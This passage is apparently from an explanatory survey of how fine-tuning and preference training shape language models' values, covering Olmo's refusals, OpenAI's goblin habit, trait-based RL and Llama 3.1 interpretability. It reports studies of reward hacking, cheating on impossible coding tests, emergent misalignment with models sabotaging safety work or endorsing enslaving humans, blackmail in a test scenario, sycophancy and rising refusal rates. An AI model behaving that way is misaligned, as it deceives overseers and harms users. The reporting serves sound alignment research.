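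However, much of this success may come from predicting how often the model refuses. For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the sample answers with the highest scores are often refusals, so a model will score lower on many values at once just by refusing less. Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent value change in DPO came from Olmo refusing less, and that their method was probably detecting this.

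A second test used queries and sample answers chosen to avoid refusals. The changes in values were still related to refusal, though less closely, which suggests that a general tendency towards caution underlies many of the 265 values. The longer account describes the prediction results as "somewhat inconclusive".

Another experiment in that account shows that the outcome depends on more than the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The team trained Olmo's SFT model with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and the model became less safe even though the chosen answers in that data are safer than the rejected ones. The chosen answers came from much older models and were often less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own, so raising their probability relative to worse answers could still make Olmo less safe. Reinforcement learning with a reward model is less prone to this problem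 because it scores the policy's own answers.

In the other experiment, the team trained the SFT model on about 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs, and trained a separate copy on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped. The gap between the answers was the same size in both runs, but the swapped labels changed the model's values more and made high-refusal values rise. Apparently, strengthening the caution that SFT had taught was easier than reversing it.

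### Why the two studies differ on preference training

The studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Bhatia and colleagues asked which side a model takes on 11 contested topics, while Sun and colleagues used everyday queries in which many values depend on whether the model answers. The preferred and rejected answers in a dataset can differ very little on abortion and still differ a lot on compliance, for example if the preferred answers do more to satisfy the user.

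The models had also been fine-tuned on different data. Olmo's SFT data had taught it to refuse harmful requests, so later training could make it less cautious. Models tuned on WildChat and Alpaca, which are general collections of conversations and instructions, may have been less cautious to begin with.

The smaller shifts in *Value Drifts* point in the same direction as Olmo's. In its detailed UltraFeedback results, which cover three methods on three topics, the share of neutral answers fell in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. In both studies, preference optimization made models somewhat less reticent. Both also show SFT teaching a form of reticence, since a WildChat model's neutral answer is often that an AI has no opinions. Neither study shows that preference training typically moves a model from one political position to the opposite one.

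### A fact about SFT, or about the usual datasets?

The experiment with synthetic pairs shows that preference optimization can change a model's stances when the data contain a clear contrast. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found that existing preference data can also supply such contrasts. They sorted the data into subsets that each favoured one of 15 values and trained models on each subset with DPO. Besides changing the intended values, the training made the models more validating and sycophantic. The finding that SFT sets values therefore depends partly on the datasets that developers commonly use for each stage.

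This also depends partly on the training methods. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared the methods while controlling the opinions in the training data. They chose American poll questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and varied each group's share of the answers from 0 to 100%. They trained Llama, Qwen and Olmo 2 base models on reworded versions of the questions, using SFT first and then DPO, reinforcement learning or both. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others.

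On questions covered in training, all the methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model gave it on more than 70% of the questions where it sided with either party. Recipes that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least.

The methods differed more when the researchers tried to undo a preference. They prepared 11 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that almost always sided with Democrats. A second round of SFT could bring every copy to an even split, using data in which 40 to 60% of the answers were Democratic. DPO on balanced data barely changed the copies' preferences. To neutralize a strong preference, DPO needed data with a clear majority of answers favoring the opposing party. With reinforcement learning, some copies could not reach an even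 split on any mixture.

These results follow from how the methods learn. SFT raises the probability of the answers in its data, whatever the model would have said. DPO measures change relative to a reference model, which here already had the preference. GRPO can learn only from differences among the answers it samples, so it has nothing to learn from if the model picks the Republican answer every time.

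Early training also affected how well a model's values persisted. Among two-stage models that ended up siding with Republicans, those that already did so after the first stage changed 2% of their answers under one intervention that left the weights unchanged, compared with 10% for those that had been neutral at that point. Two models with the same final score can therefore differ in how easily a user or developer can shift them.

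Training on the same answers can have opposite effects under SFT and DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report, describes a test on the reasoning version of the model in which further SFT on the preferred answers lowered its scores on every task. DPO on the same answers, paired with ones from a much weaker model, raised its scores in mathematics and coding. The benefit came from the contrast between good and bad answers, which SFT does not use. The test measured abilities rather than values.

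### Do short answers measure values?

Both main studies infer values from a model's reply to a single query. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that a stance doesn't show the reasons behind it. An answer that opposes immigration to protect wages counts the same as one that opposes it to preserve a national culture, although the two express different values. A neutral answer may reflect a commitment to even-handedness, or it may only be a stock disclaimer copied from ChatGPT's conversations.

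The length of an answer can also change the result. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) compared the value preferences that five models expressed in short and long answers and found only a weak correlation. Two kinds of long answer also agreed only weakly, and alignment training made the models only slightly more consistent. A stance in a 256-token reply may therefore poorly predict what the same model would argue in an essay.

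The rankings used for Olmo have a similar weakness. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* found that rankings built from the same queries could sometimes predict how models behave elsewhere, in situations unrelated to safety, but not consistently. Liu, Xu and colleagues had their models choose from numbered options, which is even less like ordinary conversation. When the models reasoned before choosing, they exaggerated the imbalance in their training data much less, so the values a model appears to have can depend on how much it reasons during the test.

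## Goblins and beneficial traits: how far a rewarded behaviour spreads

In April 2026 OpenAI explained why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. It had rewarded a playful style under one optional personality, and the habit had spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. Two months later, OpenAI researchers reported trying to make good behaviour spread in the same way, by rewarding traits such as honesty in a small part of a model's training. The spread of an odd word is easier to measure than a change in a model's values, which are hard to judge from a short answer. Both cases involved reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not say in either that human raters supplied the reward.

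### How ChatGPT picked up the habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check for both words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI only found the cause after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

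ChatGPT users could select a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of ChatGPT's other responses.

The prompt alone might explain this, because a request for playful language invites strange metaphors. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

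Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks lead to both more creatures and higher scores. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward, since an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage, but a small one could have been enough. In the formula for the ideal policy, with β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e², or about 7.

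OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that use of the two words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, a tenfold rise could take mentions of goblins from one in 100 answers to one in ten with the prompt, but from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 without it.

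Some spread is unsurprising because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. If training raised the log-odds of the word by a similar amount everywhere, its frequency would grow by about the same factor everywhere, provided it stayed rare. This could explain the equal proportional growth, but OpenAI has not tested it.

The habit could then also spread through SFT. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as SFT examples, so a word that reinforcement learning has made more common can end up in the text the next model imitates. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

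GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Imitation could explain the increase, but the original reward may also have contributed, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI did not measure the two effects separately.

### Four remedies for the goblins

OpenAI responded by changing the prompt, the reward and the training data:

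| Remedy | What it changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompt that produced most of the mentions | The model's weights, and so the habit under other prompts |
| Removing the reward for creature words | The incentive in later training | Finished models and existing SFT examples |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | What later models imitate | Finished models, and any related style without those words |
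| Adding a developer instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex | Answers in Codex | The model's weights |

Retiring the Nerdy setting in March 2026 visibly reduced GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins. This is consistent with the earlier figures, in which two thirds of the mentions came from that setting. The change did not affect the remaining third.

The developer instruction was the quickest remedy for GPT-5.5, whose training had already started when OpenAI found the cause. It was also the easiest to reverse. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want "to let the creatures run free". The command is useful only if the model still has the tendency.

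Changing the reward and the data deals with the causes, but only for models trained afterwards. Filtering the data may also be less reliable than it sounds. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT, including confusion about the date and a readiness to commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For both of these traits, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the example answers removed the trait. Deleting the same prompts from the data did not remove it, evidently because the remaining examples by the original model were enough to pass it on.

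OpenAI's filter may work better, because a distinctive word is much easier to find than a disposition to blackmail. OpenAI has not reported how often a model trained after both changes mentions goblins. It also has not described training two models that differ only in whether they received the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test of its explanation. The published figures are relative, so outsiders can't tell how many of ChatGPT's answers mentioned goblins at any stage.

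### Why a habit can outgrow its reward

A trait can become more common in training even if the reward takes no account of it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Give each answer a trait score s, such as 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average trait score then changes by

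ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance across the answers that the model gave before the step. Suppose 10% of answers mention a goblin, and a training step multiplies their probabilities by 1.18 on average and those of other answers by 0.98. The share with goblins rises to 11.8%, and the covariance is 0.018. The result is the same whether the reward favoured goblins directly or favoured jokes that happened to include them. Soubki and colleagues call the indirect case hitchhiking.

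One experiment trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end of training.

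A reward for correct arithmetic had therefore taught the model to defer to other people's answers. Following a suggestion that is usually right is itself a good way to earn the reward, so this is not a pure case of hitchhiking. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes, but the equation is true by definition, so the match mainly confirms that the researchers had sampled enough answers. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for changes between saved copies of a model but does not forecast them.

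Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying such a method to OpenAI's records might show how much of the goblin habit came from the Nerdy reward.

None of this explains why a habit rewarded under one prompt would appear under another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used SFT to teach two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins under a single system prompt. They repeated the training separately for each of 15 system prompts and for three other behaviours, including sycophancy, which produced 120 trained models. They then measured how often each behaviour appeared under prompts that were not used to train that model.

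Goblins learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to most other prompts, while goblins learned under some other prompts were largely confined to the prompt they were learned under. Before training, Zhao and colleagues had measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activations compared with no system prompt. The greater the change, the less the behaviour spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

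They explain this by supposing that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless instructed otherwise, influences its behaviour under every prompt. If so, training that alters the default persona will show up everywhere, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different character will mostly alter that character.

A correlation can't establish this, so they also ran an experiment. They first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful persona prompt as it would with no system prompt. Then they taught it a new behaviour under the playful prompt. Goblins spread somewhat further than before, as the gap between how often they appeared under the playful prompt and under the others fell from 61.9 percentage points to 51.3. For sycophancy, the gap fell from 26.0 points to 5.6.

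If the same holds for ChatGPT, the effect of the Nerdy reward may have spread because the Nerdy character was still close to ChatGPT's ordinary one. OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this. Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning that OpenAI's case began with.

They did use reinforcement learning to test a way of preventing the spread of reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is given. For example, a model might write code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in 42–55% of cases. With an added KL penalty that held the model close to a reference persona, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. InstructGPT's KL penalty did not prevent the alignment tax, so what a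 KL penalty preserves seems to depend heavily on where it measures drift and what it compares the model with.

### Rewarding good behaviour in 5% of training

OpenAI's goblin report describes an accident that the company investigated afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate attempt to produce broad effects, with a comparison model from the start. The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering.

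Each of these conversations came with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer had to retract the claim clearly, avoid inventing new citations, and offer only claims that the user could check and defend.

For one model, 95% of the reinforcement learning used OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks and 5% used these conversations. The baseline started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

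The more important tests were 53 evaluations that other researchers or other teams at OpenAI had built for different purposes, on topics such as deception, reward hacking and medical advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, by a statistically significant margin on 30, and significantly worse on three. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Sixteen of the evaluations drew on real ChatGPT traffic or similar production data, the inputs that most resemble ordinary use. The model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

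Jagadeesh and colleagues did two further runs to test whether the gains came from overlap between the training conversations and the evaluations. In one, they removed all health and science conversations from the 5%, and the model still improved on tests of health and mental-health advice. In the other, they used only health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one.

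The largest published gain in the health-only run was on programming tasks that can't be solved honestly. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although nothing in the added 5% concerned programming. The gain on a general test of misalignment was 3.7 points, which could easily have been chance. The researchers write on OpenAI's alignment blog that the spread from health to other subjects surprised them at first and partly inspired the study.

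The same behaviour can be useful in different subjects. A model that learns to admit it can't verify a medical trial may also become readier to admit that it can't make a program pass its tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and regard such shared tendencies as the reason the training works.

As a control, they also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of for the traits. On ten representative evaluations outside the training data, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Both runs used the same prompts, so the difference came from the reward. Few of the experiments on InstructGPT or Olmo separate the effect of the reward from that of the prompts so clearly.

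Luck is unlikely to explain the main result, because the control scored close to the baseline, while the health-only run and the run without health or science both did better. Luck was a concern because the trait-trained model improved by 4.7 points on a graduate-level science test and by 7.1 points on a software engineering test, which is surprising for a model trained to be fair and cautious. The error bars could not rule out a lucky run, since they reflect variation among test answers rather than among repeated training runs.

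### How much of the improvement was refusal

A model can score well on many safety tests by declining to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The largest increase was on a test of emotional reliance, from 7% to 40%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on questions that both answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that refusals do not explain the broader improvement.

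That average hides a large difference. Seven of the 20 evaluations measured the very traits that the model had trained on, and on those the average gain was 0.20. On the other 13 it was 0.06. On four of those 13, the gain nearly disappeared:

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Gain when both answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |
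| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception about images and other media | 8.3% | 15.9% | +0.011 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |

These gains suggest that part of what spread was caution, much as a general tendency to refuse lay behind many of the apparent value changes in Olmo. They are still useful if a developer wants the model to refuse requests to deceive. The programming result is stronger evidence that something other than caution spread, because there the model cheated less even though it also refused less often.

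### Pressure, further training and a replication

The trait-trained model was also harder to prompt into behaving badly. When the researchers told the models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Telling them to play a careful medical adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so the training had not made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

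Resistance to further training is less certain. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, and both the trait-trained model and its comparison became much worse at health questions. On a general misalignment test, the comparison model's score fell by 0.36 and the trait-trained model's by only 0.08. But this time the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so, as the researchers point out, the standard mixture of tasks might have provided some or all of the protection.

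In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (December 2026) tried to replicate OpenAI's result with open models and their own synthetic conversations, since OpenAI had not released its training data. They succeeded with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Trait training improved its behaviour in fields left out of training and on separate alignment tests, and made it more resistant to harmful persona prompts. The effects were much weaker in two other models, a Nemotron and Inkling-2-Small.

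They suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, and that newer models may have had less room to improve. Both clear successes so far involve models from OpenAI, so the effect may also depend on how a model was trained beforehand. The training was also much lighter than a commercial run, with 100 steps that updated only a small set of added weights. The replication makes it unlikely that OpenAI's result depended on its private data, but it gives little reason to expect a nine-point gain in any given model.

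### Emergent misalignment

Researchers had already seen bad behaviour spread in a similar way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen models. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, as *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes.

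MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments also began to sabotage safety work and cooperate with malicious users. Those models had first trained on documents that described the cheats, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared much less consistently. A habit of cheating can evidently stay fairly narrow in one model and spread in another, just as beneficial traits did in the replication.

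One explanation for both the good and the bad cases is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects and adjusts one of them, the assistant. Rewarding an honest answer about turmeric would then make the assistant a more honest character, while rewarding cheating would make it less scrupulous. Zhao and colleagues' default persona is a similar idea.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between two evaluations, though this was more than chance would produce. One common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, but most of the variation was specific to certain tests. If a single good or bad character explained all the results, a model that did well on one test should do well on most others. Character is therefore at best a partial explanation, which fits the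 uneven gains from trait training.

Anthropic found three ways to limit the spread of misbehaviour in its models: preventing the cheating, adding more varied RLHF safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to do so later without the instruction. But a training prompt doesn't always contain a habit. The Nerdy prompt explicitly called for playful language, and the goblin habit still spread. It might have spread less if the prompt had called for goblins specifically.

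### Where the rewards came from

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that ChatGPT learned to mention goblins because human raters liked them. OpenAI describes a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, but doesn't say what produced the scores. They could have come from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, or from a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. In the second case, the preference for goblins would have come from the grading model, and people may not have shared it.

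The trait study has a similar gap, because Jagadeesh and colleagues do not say who or what applied the criteria during training. OpenAI researchers chose the traits, drawing on published concerns about AI safety, and a language model wrote the conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for some of the health evaluations, but those evaluations were used only to test the finished model. In Coyne's terms for raters, whoever or whatever graded the answers was extending the designers' judgment.

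The control with a different reward doesn't fill this gap, because it changed what the reward favoured but not who supplied it. To isolate raters' preferences, a developer could have both people and a language model compare the same set of answers under the same instructions. The developer could then train a reward model on each set of labels, and a policy on each reward model, to see whether the effects of human judgments spread differently from those of a machine's. A third policy, trained on labels from a different group of people, would show whether it matters who the raters are.

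Behaviours rewarded by human raters may spread too, because the learning algorithm receives only a score for each answer. An answer that mentions goblins has the same effect on the weights whether its score comes from a person or a grading model, provided the score is the same. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 is a more direct example of human approval affecting a model's behaviour, since users' ratings contributed to it. The source of the reward does, however, affect which behaviours earn high scores.

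## Llama 3.1 8B: what alignment training changes inside the network

A model that gives balanced answers about abortion may have lost the partisan associations it learned in pretraining, or it may still have them and seldom express them. Its answers alone can't show which, so Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, looked inside a network in *The Neutral Mask* (2026). Tam compared the base version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the Instruct version, which Meta had tuned to act as an assistant. Tam concluded that tuning left the model's partisan structure in place but disconnected it from what the model writes. The evidence that the structure survived is good, but the evidence that it was disconnected is much weaker.

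### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

As Llama 3.1 8B reads a text, each of its 32 layers computes 4,096 activations for every token. We can treat these activations as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a list of 4,096 coefficients. Multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding the results gives a score for how far the text lies along that direction.

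A linear probe finds a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of text. For an earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the Instruct model and used logistic regression on the activations to predict each author's party. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. In the earliest layers, it did little better than chance.

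A probe can show that a network holds some information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes, then check whether the text changes.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns many directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them. Tam's autoencoder had 32,768 features and used 64 at a time. The features come without names, so researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

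### Tam's comparison of the two models

Tam gave both models the openings of 84 sentences about political disputes, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model began a neutral description of the proposal.

The partisan scores of the 84 prompts also moved closer together. They ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model (standard deviation 0.235) and from −0.011 to 0.388 in the Instruct model (standard deviation 0.07). The base model's highest score came from a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, so one extreme value doesn't explain the difference.

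Tam then picked out five features whose most typical tweets were recognizably partisan, such as attacks on Joe Biden or calls for progressive legislation. The base model occasionally activated some of them, but the Instruct model activated none of them on any prompt. Across the 84 prompts, the Instruct model also activated only 244 different features from the dictionary, compared with 706 for the base model.

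In the steering tests, Tam added single feature directions to both models as they responded to 12 prompts. The base model called the federal government's diversity programmes "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature added and a moral imperative with the progressive feature added, while the Instruct model described them neutrally in both cases. The partisan score moved by the same amount in both models because adding a fixed vector changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever the model does next. Tam took the difference in the texts as proof that tuning had cut the causal link between partisan directions and the model's writing.

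### Did tuning disconnect the partisan structure?

Tam trained the probe on the Instruct model's own activations, so information about party clearly survived tuning. This is expected and isn't a sign that training failed, because a model can't summarize both sides of the Medicare debate without representing what each side says.

Tam's earlier experiments are evidence against a disconnection. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam pushed the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction instead of along one feature. When pushed left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be a fairer way to provide healthcare. When pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an apparently made-up quotation to a Republican congressman. If tuning had cut the link, these pushes should not have changed the model's position.

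Both sets of results can be right if the Instruct model needs a stronger or broader push than the base model to produce partisan writing. In the later tests, pushing along the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as pushing equally hard along the full direction. Tuning seems to have made partisan writing harder to trigger, which is a weaker claim than Tam's.

The inactivity of the five features after alignment training is also less striking because they were rarely active in the base model. Tam's examples show seven activations out of a possible 420 (five features on 84 prompts). Six of the seven were of a feature that Tam linked to social justice advocacy, and three of those six were on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Either the label is wrong or the feature responds to more than politics.

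The scores have a similar problem. Tam fitted the probe to the Instruct model and accepts that the base model's scores along the same direction may not measure partisanship, so the narrower spread doesn't measure how much less partisan the model became. Even the Instruct model's scores are hard to interpret, because its texts were neutral but averaged 0.169, above the average for Republican tweets (0.080). Tam traces about two thirds of the Instruct model's average to a constant in the autoencoder. Tam also found that most of the contribution from features came from one that responds to formal writing with numbered points, a style more common among the Republican tweets.

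Prompt formatting might also explain some of the narrowing. In *The Neutral Mask* the Instruct model opened its replies as an assistant would, but in *The Amplifying Mirror* it continued the sentences it was given. Developers usually wrap a chat model's prompts in fixed markers that a base model's prompts lack. Tam does not report the format, or which token the scores came from. If they came from a marker that ended every prompt, the Instruct model's scores would have been more alike regardless of how tuning affected its politics. Running both models with and without the markers would test this.

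Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted a separate direction in each model to distinguish true statements from false ones, instead of using the shared probe. Their models included the same two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The direction was much the same before and after tuning. A probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 81–99% accuracy, about as well as a probe trained on the Instruct model itself.

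By contrast, tuning changed the direction linked to refusing requests. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Tuning can therefore preserve one direction and replace another in the same network, and Tam's single probe can't show whether it preserved or replaced the direction for partisanship.

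Du and colleagues also found that the base and tuned models store simple facts in nearly the same places. Activations copied from the base model into the tuned one almost always carried the fact with them, but copying in the other direction often failed. Tuning kept the old representations of these facts and added new ones.

### What the case says about RLHF

The subtitle of *The Neutral Mask* credits RLHF with the changes, but the revised paper says that Meta tuned Llama 3.1 with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, not reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains to imitate it. Preferences therefore helped shape the Instruct model, but not through RLHF in the strict sense.

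The comparison also includes only the base and finished models, so it can't show which training stage made the answers neutral. SFT is a strong candidate, since Bhatia and colleagues found that it could make a smaller Llama far more neutral before any preference training.

Researchers could separate the effects of the training stages with Ai2's Tülu 3 models, which start from the same Llama 3.1 8B base and are available both after SFT and after DPO. Fitting a new probe at each stage would show whether and when the partisan direction changed. To test RLHF itself, researchers would need another copy of the base model trained with RLHF.

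### DPO as a push in one direction

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization (DPO). For each of a set of new prompts, they subtracted the model's final-layer activations before training from those after it. The differences pointed in nearly the same direction for every prompt, with cosine similarities to the average difference mostly between 0.92 and 0.96 (1 means exactly the same direction). Adding a single direction to the untuned model's activations reproduced much of DPO's effect, although adding too much of it made the text worse. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves without changing its beliefs.

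Part of the argument is mathematical. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activations with a vector for that token. The gap between two tokens' scores is the dot product of the activations with the difference between the two vectors, so DPO pushes the activations along that difference. Each preference pair contains different words and so gives a different push. In experiments on small models and two datasets, the pushes added up to one shared direction, but the algebra doesn't imply that they will.

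The approximation also leaves out the part of each prompt's shift that is at right angles to the average. At a similarity of 0.94, this part is about a third as long as the whole shift, and it could contain whatever the model learned about particular kinds of prompt. The team set β to 1, which holds the model closer to its reference than the lower values many projects use, so heavier training might produce a more complicated change. The claim about beliefs goes beyond these measurements, because activations in the last layer can't show how the earlier layers produced them.

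A shift in one direction can still transform a model's behaviour. Suppose the shift adds 3 to the score of a word that begins a refusal and leaves the other words' scores unchanged. If that word had a 5% chance of coming first, it now has a 51% chance. When the model picks it, the rest of the answer follows from that opening, even if nothing else in the network has changed.

### Why training may concentrate on the opening words

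Qi and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training changes a model's token probabilities mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. Give every complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1, and let h_t be the expected score after the first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Young proves that the contribution of position t to the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights, is

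G_t = E[ Cov( h_t, ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t) ) ].

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the text before it, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises that token's probability fastest. The covariance is over the possible tokens at position t. If they all lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing.

A model might refuse a dangerous request half the time, beginning with "Sorry", and otherwise comply, beginning with "Sure". If a refusal scores 0 and compliance scores 1, the expected harm is 0.5 before the first word and either 0 or 1 after it. If no later word can change the expected harm, the whole training signal falls on the first word. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the harm horizon. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for SFT and DPO in a different way.

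If this is right, more data or longer training would not make such safeguards deeper, because the usual objective does not train the model to recover from a bad start. Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover, which would provide a training signal throughout the answer. However, the model would have to move further from its original behaviour and may lose some fluency or knowledge.

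Young's paper contains no experiments, and its conclusion depends on what the reward measures. The last line of an explanation may change a rater's judgment of whether it is correct, and one slanted paragraph near the end can make an answer politically unbalanced. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect shallow training in refusals, where the opening often decides the outcome, but not in everything RLHF teaches.

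Even for refusals, the model's behaviour can change at positions where the signal is zero. The network uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first word can also change later ones. Young shows that, under the theory's assumptions, these side effects don't affect harm.

### How many weights move

DPO, like reinforcement learning, tends to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the Tülu 3 model built on Llama 3.1 8B. None of the ten models they studied was trained by RLHF in the strict sense, because the reinforcement learning models learned from mathematics and other checkable tasks.

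The training method turned out to matter less than where the answers came from. The table gives the share of weights left unchanged in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Answers close to what the model already writes | Answers unlike the model's own |
|---|---|---|
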